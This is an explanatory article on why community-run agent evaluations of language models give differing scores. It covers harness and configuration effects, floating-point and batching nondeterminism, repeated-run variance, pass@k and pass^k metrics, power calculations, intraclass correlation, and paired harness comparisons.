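# Reproducibility of community-run agent evaluations of language models

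## What community-run agent evaluations are and what it means to reproduce one

An evaluation of a language model is a test in which someone gives the model an input, applies a rule to the output and reports a score. In early tests, evaluators mostly asked single questions and marked single answers. Models now also work as agents. Software runs the model in a loop where it acts through tools or messages, receives the results and acts again. Evaluators test whole stretches of this work, such as repairing a program, handling a customer's refund or playing a game against other models.

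In a community-run evaluation, people outside the model's developer design, run or contribute to the test, and participation is open or the results are public. Individuals and small groups run studies and post them on blogs and forums. *Teaching AI Agents to Play Nice*, for example, describes a weekend project by cortwave in which two agents chatted and then played a game of trust. Organisers hold open competitions, such as *MINDGAMES* (2026), which drew 944 agents from 76 teams. A few projects run continuously in public, such as the AI Village, where 13 models were working together for four hours each weekday when one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote *A call for experiments in LLM villages*. Shared databases collect scores from many contributors. The model-hosting company Hugging Face opened one in early 2026, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model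 Benchmarking* (2026), and EvalEval explains how to link a score there to a fuller record of the test.

These sources often report different results for what looks like the same model. Whether the difference is meaningful depends on what each person ran.

### How an agent test works

On its own a model takes in text, puts out text and stops. It keeps no memory between calls, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) points out, and it cannot execute anything. The harness supplies the rest. The harness is all the software around the model in a test: prompts, tools, memory, control loop, stopping rule and execution environment. For a task such as repairing a login page that accepts empty passwords, a test goes roughly like this:

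1. The harness sends the model its instructions, a description of the available tools and the task.
2. The model returns text, which may contain a request to open a file or run a command.
3. The harness parses that text, carries out the request in the environment (here a copy of the program's files) and adds the result to the model's next input.
4. The loop repeats until the model declares the task finished or the harness reaches a limit on turns, tokens or time. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.)
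5. A grader, which can be code, another model or a person, turns what happened into a score.

An agent's trajectory is the complete record of what it received, wrote and did in one attempt. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. An agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation, so a grader that reads the trajectory and one that checks the database may score the same attempt differently.

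Many authors use "scaffold" to mean the whole harness, and Hugging Face wrote its glossary partly because researchers at a 2026 conference could not agree on how the two terms differ. The narrower term "prompting scaffold" is useful for the instructions and reasoning steps that the harness gives the model.

Agents rarely do the same thing twice, so evaluators summarise results on pass-or-fail tasks with three measures. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a test in which agents serve simulated customers, introduced pass^k because customer service needs an agent that works every time, whereas a programmer with good tests can discard failed attempts. An agent that solves a task 75% of the time has a pass^3 of about 42% and a pass@3 of about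 98%.

That arithmetic holds for a single task, but not for averages over tasks of varying difficulty. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their coding agents ten times on 500 software-repair tasks for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. One agent had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had been equally hard for that agent, its pass@5 would have been about 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together because the agent solved some tasks nearly always and others nearly never. Both 53% and 16% are correct scores for this agent on these tasks, so a post that gives one of them without naming the measure is nearly useless for comparison.

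### The score belongs to a configuration

Anthropic says that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model working together. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses the word "configuration" for the exact system and conditions being tested. A full configuration includes the model version, the harness, the settings, the tasks, any other agents and the grader.

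The harness can change the result of an evaluation. OpenAI gives the example of a harness that saves the state of the work and retries failed actions. A model may finish a long task in this harness but never finish it in a simpler one, and someone who ran only the simpler harness would report that the model lacks the ability. The research group Epoch AI reports that switching only the harness changes scores on SWE-bench Verified, the task set that Bjarnason and colleagues used, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. These are the largest gaps and probably not typical, but papers in the field claim progress on differences of two or three points.

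Setup choices affect scores less on plain question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI also varied the prompt and the sampling settings on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, and got averages between 74% and 80%, a spread no wider than it saw with an unchanged setup. An agent uses the harness dozens of times in one attempt, so each setup choice has many more chances to affect the result.

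### An invented example: 62% and 31%

In a hypothetical case, two volunteers, Ana and Ben, each post results from a three-agent repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Both name the same model. Ana reports that it cooperated in 62% of its decisions, and Ben reports 31%. Neither post contains much beyond the number and a chart.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players choose at the same moment to cooperate or to defect. The usual points for one player are:

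| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 5 | 1 |

A player who defects earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, so defecting always earns more. Yet two defectors earn only 1 point each, while two cooperators earn 3 each. Repeating the game gives players a reason to cooperate, since each can punish a defection in the next round. A known final round undermines that reason. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players should defect there. Since both will defect in the last round anyway, neither has a reason to cooperate in the second-last round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If the players don't know which round is last, this argument fails and cooperation can be rational.

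Ana and Ben both say they used the three-player version from *MINDGAMES*. A game lasts five rounds. In each round, every agent sends one free-form message, then chooses separately whether to cooperate with or defect against each of its two opponents, which makes 30 decisions per game. The table gives the scores for each pair. Three steady cooperators earn 6 points each per round. A lone defector among them earns 10, while the other two earn 3 each. The highest total wins, and players who tie at the top all win.

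In a test with several agents, unlike in a coding task, each agent's output becomes part of the others' input. For example, two agents that start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move will cooperate in all five rounds of a game. But if one defects by accident in round one, the other retaliates in round two, just as the first returns to cooperation, and they keep alternating until the end. That one slip turns five of their ten decisions into defections. A tiny difference between Ana's setup and Ben's could grow in the same way.

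What might that difference be? Almost any part of the configuration is a candidate, and published versions of the game vary most of them.

Ana and Ben may have tested different versions of the model under the same name, if the developer changed it between Ana's games and Ben's. They may have bought access from different providers. Epoch AI found that some providers cut replies short, and that one did not receive the requested reasoning effort, so the low, medium and high settings performed alike. Ana and Ben may also have set different limits on reply length, or a different temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token.

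The wording can also differ. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) labels the two options "blue" and "yellow" to keep the familiar game from shaping the answers, while Ana may have written "cooperate" and "defect". In principle, the stated objective matters too. If everyone has cooperated up to the last round, an agent told to maximise its points gains 4 by defecting against both opponents, while an agent told only to win gains nothing, because a tie already counts as a win. Some models may ignore the distinction. In *When LLMs Play Games*, a personal blog post, sohv told Claude in turn to maximise the joint score, its own score and its lead over the opponent, and got complete mutual cooperation all three times. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) pilots several prompts and keeps the most consistent, which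 makes the result steadier but still limits it to one prompt.

Ana or Ben may have changed the rules without thinking the change worth mentioning. In cortwave's game, players who both cooperated got 2 coins each, while a lone cheater gained 3 and the victim lost 1. The two-player version in *Skill Issue* (2026) lasts ten rounds, with a fixed number of messages before each decision. The prompt in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) states the number of rounds, and Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) varied the probability that the game would end. *CoopEval* found that recent models consistently defect in a single-round game. sohv found complete cooperation, so published results already cover more or less the whole range from defection to cooperation.

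How much the agents remember may also affect the results. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds agents could see, from none to 80, and linked longer recall to less cooperative intent. In a five-round game, the harness might give agents the full history, the last round or only the scoreboard.

The opponents could be copies of the same model, other models or simple scripts, and they could stay the same or change between rounds. *Large language models converge* uses scripted opponents because they give every model identical conditions, but the results are weak evidence of how a model plays against partners that adapt.

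The program also needs a rule for replies it cannot read. Suppose half of a model's replies are empty or garbled, and the model cooperates in 62% of the readable ones. For the same set of replies, a program that discards the unreadable ones reports 62% cooperation, one that records them as defection reports 31%, and one that records them as cooperation, as *MINDGAMES* does, reports 81%. "Cooperation rate" can also mean either the share of single choices that are cooperative or the share of encounters in which both players cooperate. If 62% of single choices are cooperative and the choices are independent, both players cooperate in only about 38% of encounters. Ana or Ben may also have had an unusual handful of games by chance.

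### Rerun, reproduction, replication

In a rerun, the same team repeats the same configuration. In a reproduction, another team repeats the recorded configuration. In a replication, anyone tests the same claim with a new configuration. Ben wrote his own program, so he did not try to reproduce Ana's result. At most, he tried to replicate the claim that this model mostly cooperates.

Until 2020, the computing society ACM used "reproduced" and "replicated" the other way round in the badges it awards to papers whose results others have confirmed, so older papers can be misleading. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two words to match the rest of science.

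"The same result" also needs a definition. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes three standards and asks evaluators to state before the run which one they will use. Bitwise replay requires identical tokens and is useful for debugging. Task-level reproducibility allows the wording to change as long as the score stays within a set tolerance. Statistical reproducibility requires overall figures to agree within a declared interval across repeated runs. The statistical standard is usually the realistic one for conversations among three agents. If Ana had declared an interval of 57% to 67%, a stranger who ran her program and got 59% would have reproduced her result, even if no two games matched.

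A result can pass one of these checks and fail another. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) found this kind of fault in their own earlier work. Seven models had played a 15-round Prisoner's Dilemma, and recorded cooperation fell to 0.76 in the late rounds. The harness capped each reply at 1,024 tokens. In 78% of its moves, one model, Kimi K2, used all of these tokens on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the program silently recorded as defection. When only valid replies were counted, cooperation stayed between 0.89 and 0.95 throughout.

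A rerun would have shown the same decline, and so would a reproduction by other people using the same code, because both would have repeated the fault. A replication with a higher cap would very likely have found no such decline. The first version of the paper credited Kimi K2 with "strategic defection timing", a claim the authors have withdrawn. The fault also made the ratings of models that had answered properly 116 to 144 points too low in this game, because they had played against an opponent whose defections came from the program rather than the model.

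Commercial models also make these categories harder to apply. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) applies ACM's definitions to studies that used such models and finds that a repeat fits neither, since the model may have changed and the published materials are often incomplete. Some repeats do get reasonably close. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* confirmed "to a large degree" an earlier study of agents sharing a common resource, then extended it to newer models. Nobody can now repeat Pechon-Elkins and Chun's experiment with all seven original models, because OpenAI has retired one and Google has withdrawn another. Other people can still test whether language models cooperate in a long game with a hidden end.

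## Repeated runs of an unchanged setup

Rerunning an unchanged program usually produces a different score. It is therefore useful to know how much Ana's 62% would change on a rerun before looking for a hidden difference between her program and Ben's. If reruns of one configuration typically differ by three points, a three-point lead in a single comparison is weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

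### Why identical requests return different text

At each step a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving engine (the program that runs the model and answers requests) picks one. Normally the engine samples, meaning it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting adjusts the probabilities before the draw, and a low temperature favours the most likely tokens more strongly. At temperature 0 the engine always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should give the same text every time.

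Repeated runs of an unchanged setup often give different results because of rounding. Computers store the numbers in a model's calculations in floating point, with a fixed number of significant digits, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1230 gives 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He added the same eight numbers in thousands of random orders and got 102 different totals.

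A model's calculations consist largely of long sums, and adding the numbers in a different order changes the rounding, which shifts the token probabilities very slightly. This usually has no effect. But if "search" has a probability of 0.3001 and "check" has 0.3000, the shift can reverse their ranking. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the text can then differ between runs.

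He argues that parallel processing on the graphics processor (GPU) is not why the order changes between two identical requests. Many engineers blame it because a GPU's many cores may finish in an unpredictable order. But the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gives exactly the same numbers each time, and the calculation that produces a token normally uses no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first.

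The main cause, according to He, is batching. For speed, a server processes requests together if they arrive at about the same time. Each core can compute whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then combines the partial results, which changes the order of addition. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at the time. The server would return the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but users cannot see or control each other's requests.

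He tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0. The replies, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". He then replaced the engine's low-level routines with "batch-invariant" ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical.

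Making the engine batch-invariant slows it down. On a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the ordinary engine, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one, which still took about 62% longer than the ordinary engine. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of about 34% for a second implementation, released later the same month.

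Hardware can also change the order of operations, as batch size does. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the GPUs change replies even at temperature 0, most of all in reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Batch-invariant routines do not guarantee the same output when an operator splits the model across a different number of GPUs, a problem that *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* addresses. Someone who wants to replay Ana's games token for token would therefore need her hardware arrangement as well as her code.

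### What serving engines and commercial services offer

People who run open-weight models themselves can now request repeatable output in vLLM and SGLang, the two engines with published instructions for it. Users have to turn the feature on in both. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* says the feature is still in beta and may reduce speed, and lists the hardware and models that the developers have checked. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* also covers temperatures above 0. At those temperatures, the engine adds numbers in a fixed order and uses a fixed seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, so the same seed always produces the same reply and different seeds produce different ones.

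The switch is worth testing on the machine that will run the evaluation. In their seminar report *Batch-invariance*, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tried the first version of vLLM's code on several small models and found that none was batch-invariant on their machines. They did not test the model that vLLM's developers had used, and the code has changed a good deal since.

Users of commercial models have much less assurance of repeatable results. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, marks the seed setting as deprecated and promises only a best effort at repeatability. OpenAI recommends a newer interface for new projects, but a user complains in the forum post *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that it has no seed setting. Google Cloud also describes its seed as a best effort in *Adjust parameter values*, and in *Content generation parameters*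 it calls replies at temperature 0 "mostly deterministic". Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that replies can vary even when both the seed and the system fingerprint, a code that identifies the server's configuration, are the same.

In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic tells developers using Claude Fable 5.2 to leave out temperature and two related sampling settings. Requests with certain values for these settings fail. Evaluators therefore cannot count on being able to run every current model at temperature 0.

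Fixing the seed or setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee identical runs, even where these settings are available. A seed fixes the random draws, but the token probabilities can still shift with the server's load, so the same draw can select a different token. Temperature 0 removes the random draws, but when two tokens are nearly tied, a small shift in their probabilities can still change which one is chosen. Runs can also differ for reasons outside the model. A search engine may return new results, a web service may limit requests, or a slow reply may exceed the harness's time limit.

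If Ana's program always produced the same ten games, rerunning it would only confirm that she had reported them correctly. To find out whether those games were unusually favorable, she also needs to run different ones. With a self-hosted model, she can make the games both varied and repeatable by using a new seed for each game and publishing the list of seeds.

### Ten runs each of twelve configurations

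The coding study by Bjarnason and colleagues gives the most detailed evidence here of how much scores vary between runs. They tested twelve configurations, combining three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each one ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. This produced 60,000 trajectories with 1.88 million tool calls.

Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it with extra training for coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model. The two harnesses are nano-agent, the team's own minimal design, and R2E-Gym, which has more features and which DeepSWE-preview's developers used in training. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved over ten runs, followed by the standard deviation in percentage points, which measures how far a single run typically falls from the average.

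| Model and temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview, 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym, for instance, scored between 21.4% and 26.4% at its usual temperature. If one team published the lower score and a rival later published the higher one, the rival would appear to have made a five-point improvement, even though the two agents were identical.

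Setting the temperature to 0 did not make scores more repeatable. In all six pairs the standard deviation stayed the same or went up. The increases may be due to chance, since ten runs estimate a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value. The setting also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points with nano-agent and 15 with R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2's score hardly changed.

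The team also looked for the first token where two runs of the same task differed. With nano-agent at the usual temperature, the median was token 5 for DeepSWE-preview and token 9 for Qwen3-32B. At temperature 0, the medians were tokens 56 and 32, respectively, still within about the first 1% of the trajectory.

One pair of runs shows how such a difference can decide the outcome. The task was to change a component of Django, a library for building websites. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At the next token, one run continued with "search" for the component and the other with "check" the source code. The first then searched only the file presumed to contain the component, inserted its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded.

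This is a single case, chosen to illustrate the point. Many runs must differ in wording and still reach the same result, or the scores would vary far more than they do. Early divergence between two runs doesn't show how often the first difference is the one that affects the result.

For each task, Bjarnason and colleagues estimated pass@k and pass^k from all ten attempts. Let *m* be the number of attempts at a task, *c* the number that succeeded, and C(*a*, *b*) the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Then, for that task:

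- pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)
- pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

The fraction in the first formula is the share of ways to choose *k* attempts that include only failures. The fraction in the second is the share that include only successes. Suppose an agent solves a task in 8 of 10 attempts. Only two attempts failed, so any five include a success and pass@5 is 100%. Of the 252 ways to choose five attempts, 56 include only successes, so pass^5 is 22%. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

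Devstral-2 with nano-agent had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. It solved about half the tasks in all five runs and about another quarter in only some of them. The largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5 was 24.9 points, for the same model with R2E-Gym at temperature 0. The paper's introduction incorrectly describes this figure as the gap between best-case and worst-case performance. That gap, from pass^5 to pass@5, is larger, at 37.4 points for DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym.

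It is unclear how far these results apply to other tests, since they all come from one coding benchmark. The three models all have open weights and represent only two families, because one is a retrained version of another. Both harnesses keep the full history of an attempt in the model's input, whereas many products summarise old steps, and the study did not test whether summarising adds variation. The team expects results to vary more on longer tasks, which is plausible but also untested here. However, they cite another group's experiments on the same benchmark with a median standard deviation of 1.2 points, so the size of the effect is at least not unique to their own setup.

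### How many runs a comparison needs

The standard deviation makes it possible to calculate how many runs are enough. Suppose two agents truly differ by Δ points, and the scores of each vary between runs with standard deviation σ. The number of runs that each agent needs is

*n* ≥ 2 × ((*z*₁ + *z*₂) × σ / Δ)²

Here *z*₁ is 1.96 if the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference where there is none, and *z*₂ is 0.84 if the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power of the test).

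The median σ in the coding study was 1.5 points. For a difference of 2 points, the expression in brackets is 2.8 × 1.5 / 2 = 2.1. Squaring and doubling it gives 8.8, so each agent needs about nine runs to detect the difference. Halving the difference to 1 point quadruples the number of runs to 36 per agent, while a 5-point difference needs only two. The number of runs also depends heavily on σ. For a 2-point difference, the steadiest configuration in the study would need two runs and the least steady would need 13.

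If each agent is run once and the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, a comparison has only about a 16% chance of detecting a true 2-point difference. The worse agent would score higher in roughly one comparison in six. Similar odds apply to papers that report gains of two or three points from one run of each agent.

Small groups usually have fewer than 500 tasks, which makes σ larger because good and bad luck cancel out less over fewer tasks. If individual tasks vary as much as they did in the coding study, a set of 50 tasks has a σ of about 4.7 points, and detecting a 2-point difference takes almost 90 runs per agent. In both cases the total is around 4,400 attempts per agent, which is more than most volunteers can pay for. A group that can afford only a few hundred attempts can still look for large differences, and it would help to state in advance how large a difference its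 test could detect.

The formula treats σ as known. An evaluator who has to estimate it from the same nine runs needs perhaps one run more.

### Separating hard tasks from inconsistent agents

Nine runs on the same 500 tasks show which agent is better on those 500 tasks. A claim about coding tasks in general also depends on which tasks happened to be in the set, and more runs do nothing about that. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, separated the two kinds of variation with a statistic from psychology and medicine, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

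ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

The between-task variance σ_b² measures how much average scores differ between tasks, and the within-task variance σ_w² measures how much scores differ between repeated attempts at the same task. If an agent always passes some tasks and always fails the rest, the ICC is 1. If it is equally likely to pass every task, results differ only by chance and the ICC is 0.

The team, from the search company You.com, gave most of its agents 64 attempts at each question. One question set was GAIA, whose 165 questions call for web search, calculation and other tools, at three levels of difficulty. The other was a random sample of 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires an agent to combine facts from several documents. The table shows two OpenAI models, both with web search.

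| Questions | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 (53) | 22.7% | 0.561 | 62.3% | 0.774 |
| GAIA level 2 (86) | 23.2% | 0.662 | 54.2% | 0.745 |
| GAIA level 3 (26) | 6.6% | 0.304 | 44.2% | 0.629 |
| FRAMES (50) | 63.5% | 0.735 | 77.3% | 0.496 |

Across all eight models tested on FRAMES, the ICC ranged from 0.50 to 0.74. A substantial part of the variation in almost every row therefore comes from chance differences between runs of the same question. Some of these differences may not come from the agent. Another model graded the answers, and the team did not check how consistent its grading was. Any query that took longer than 120 seconds was also counted as wrong, so a busy server would make the agent look inconsistent.

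The ICC is a ratio, and it can be low either because attempts vary a lot or because the questions are all about equally hard for the agent. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC rises too. GPT-4o failed more than 93% of its attempts at GAIA's third level, which is fairly consistent behaviour, and its ICC was low partly because there was so little difference between questions. From the published figures, its within-question variance works out at about 0.04, against 0.09 for GPT-5. A single run over the 26 questions would then have a standard deviation of about 4 points for GPT-4o and 6 for GPT-5, even though GPT-5's ICC was twice as high.

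To judge a gain in accuracy, an evaluator needs the uncertainty of the difference itself. Where two agents answer the same questions, it is best to compare them question by question, as Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend. The ICC is more useful for planning, because the two variances determine how uncertain an average is. For *n* tasks with *T* attempts at each,

variance of the average = σ_b² / *n* + σ_w² / (*nT*)

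More attempts per task shrink only the second term. GPT-5's accuracy at GAIA's third level was measured over 1,664 attempts, yet the 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to 60% because there are only 26 questions. With a fixed budget, it is therefore better to add tasks before adding attempts per task. In the team's example of 400 attempts, 100 tasks with 4 attempts each give a standard error (the square root of the variance of the average) 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 each. The example assumes that σ_b² is five times σ_w², a higher ratio than in any of the team's own results. If the two are equal, the reduction is still 65%. An evaluator needs at least two attempts at some tasks to estimate the two variances separately.

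Mustahsan and colleagues found that their ICC estimates settled after 8 to 16 attempts per question on GAIA's first two levels and after about 32 on the third. For GPT-4o on the third level, the estimate fell from 0.43 with two attempts to 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64.

Much of this fall probably comes from their formula, which uses the variance of the questions' average scores as σ_b². An average of two attempts still varies a lot by chance, which inflates this estimate. If the true ICC were 0.30, the formula would give about 0.48 from two attempts and 0.36 from eight. The usual correction subtracts σ_w² / *T*, and with it an evaluator could probably get a rough ICC from fewer attempts. The figures of 8 to 32 are for estimating the ICC, while the number of runs needed to compare two agents comes from the power calculation.

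The same arithmetic gives an ICC of roughly 0.5 for the coding study, in which DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of 500 tasks with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. That is at the low end of the range for FRAMES, so chance seems to have affected results to a broadly similar degree in the two studies, although their tasks and models differed.

### Agents in the same game

Agents in the same game respond to each other, so their results are not independent. For example, all the agents may cooperate in one game and none in another, depending on whether the game turns friendly or hostile. Statistically, agents within a game resemble repeated attempts at one task, so the formula for the variance of an average applies with games in place of tasks.

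Suppose an evaluator runs 20 games with five agents each and records one cooperation score per agent, for a total of 100 records. Suppose the ICC is 0.5, so half of the variation is between games and half is between agents in the same game. If the total variance is 1, the variance of the average score is 0.5/20 + 0.5/100 = 0.03, compared with 1/100 = 0.01 for 100 independent records. The average is therefore only as precise as one from about 33 independent records (1/0.03).

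A quicker way to get the same answer is to divide the number of records by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC, where *m* is the number of agents per game. Here the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 100 records are equivalent to about 33 independent ones. An evaluator who treats all 100 as independent will report error bars that are too narrow by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. Adding agents to each game helps little, because 20 games at this ICC can never be equivalent to more than 40 independent records, however many agents each has. Doubling the number of games to 40, with five agents each, raises the equivalent number of independent records from about 33 to about 67.

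The effect is more severe when the evaluator counts single decisions. Ana and Ben's game has 30 decisions, so if each of them played ten games, each has 300 decisions. If these were independent, the gap between 62% and 31% would be about eight standard errors, which would look conclusive. But if decisions within a game have an ICC of 0.5, the 300 decisions provide only as much information as about 19 independent ones. The gap is then about two standard errors, near the limit of what chance could plausibly produce, so Ana and Ben might disagree this much even if they had run the same program.

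The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and the true value will depend on the game, the agents and the measure. In a game with exactly one winner, the correlation between agents' wins is negative because one agent's win is the others' loss. The average win rate of five agents is then always 20% and contains no information, although comparing two agents' wins within the same games can still be informative.

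Ana does not need to know the correlation in advance. She can calculate one cooperation rate for each game and work out the standard error from how much those rates differ. Ten games then count as ten observations, however many decisions each game contains.

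## Experiments that change only the harness

If Ana's and Ben's scores differ by more than reruns can explain, the next thing to check is the harness, since each of them wrote their own. Several groups have measured the harness's effect by changing it while keeping the model and tasks the same. Some report almost no effect on pass rates, while others report that scores nearly double. The results differ mostly because the groups changed different things.

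### The paired design

In a paired experiment, the same model attempts the same tasks under two harnesses, and the evaluator compares the outcomes task by task. Only tasks that the model passes under one harness and fails under the other help show which harness is better. If the harnesses are equally good, each of these tasks is equally likely to favor either one, and McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

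Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, used this design to compare two configurations of one harness on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The plain configuration kept the full history of the attempt in the model's input and stopped when the history filled the context window, the most text the model can take in at once. The managed configuration shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when the model repeated itself.

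| Context window (tokens) | Solved, plain | Solved, managed | Only managed solved | Only plain solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 | 34 | 5 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 | 20 | 9 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 | 9 | 10 |

A 34-to-5 split is very unlikely to occur by chance (p < 0.0001), while a 9-to-10 split would be expected if the two configurations were equally good. Even so, 11% of the tasks changed outcome in the largest window.

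In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent) and reran many of the combinations unchanged. On 45 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, a rerun changed a median of 13% of outcomes, the same as swapping the harness, while swapping the model changed 26%. A list of tasks that "only harness A can solve" may therefore reflect little more than luck.

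Their figures also show that 45 tasks are too few to detect small differences reliably. Two runs disagree on about six of the tasks, and even if all six favor the same run, p = 0.03. A test of this size would miss a true difference of 13 percentage points about half the time. With 445 tasks, a test would detect a 5-point difference 80% of the time.

### Which parts of a harness move the score

Some harnesses give the model separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. Others give it only bash, the command line, which can do all three. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two tool sets using a purpose-built harness with parts that can be switched on and off. The tests were SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

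| Model | SWE-bench, all tools | SWE-bench, bash only | Terminal-Bench, all tools | Terminal-Bench, bash only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 3.4 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 | 42.4 | 28.1 | 23.6 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 | 69.4 | 44.9 | 50.6 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6 | 45.4 | 37.1 | 43.8 |

The smallest model kept calling tools it no longer had, which ended 66% of its bash-only attempts at Terminal-Bench. The largest model did slightly better with bash alone, at about half the cost on SWE-bench. Mistral's model lost 23 points on one benchmark and gained 7 on the other, but the gain was not statistically significant.

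Context trimming had the largest effect in this study. An agent's history grows with every step, so a long attempt eventually fills the context window. The harness can then end the attempt, cut old tool results down to a stub, or prompt the model for a summary. Some form of trimming raised the four models' average score on SWE-bench Verified by 35.7 points with a 32,000-token window, 15.9 points with 64,000, 5.5 with 96,000 and 2.7 with 128,000. The share of untrimmed attempts that filled the window fell from 79% at the smallest size to 9% at the largest. The choice of trimming method hardly affected accuracy. Two of the methods let the model retrieve deleted results, but in 36 of 64 settings it never did.

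Lewis's table shows the same pattern, and the managed configuration also helped three other models in the smallest window. However, Lewis tested trimming and loop detection as one package, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The managed configuration made about twice as many model calls in the smallest window, because the plain one stopped earlier.

How a harness handles interrupted replies can matter just as much. With Qwen3.8-27B on 445 tasks, Liu and Han found that OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. When a reply hit the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. 34 OpenCode attempts ended this way, and 33 of them failed. Those failures amount to 7.4 points, though the model would have failed some of the tasks anyway. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased OpenCode's successes from 86 to 99 out of 146,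 which suggests the same cause but is not statistically significant.

A harness may also make the model keep a written plan. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, this raised the smallest model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 11.6 points, largely because without a plan the model tended to stop before editing anything. For the largest model, it cut costs by about 30% and lowered the score by 2 points.

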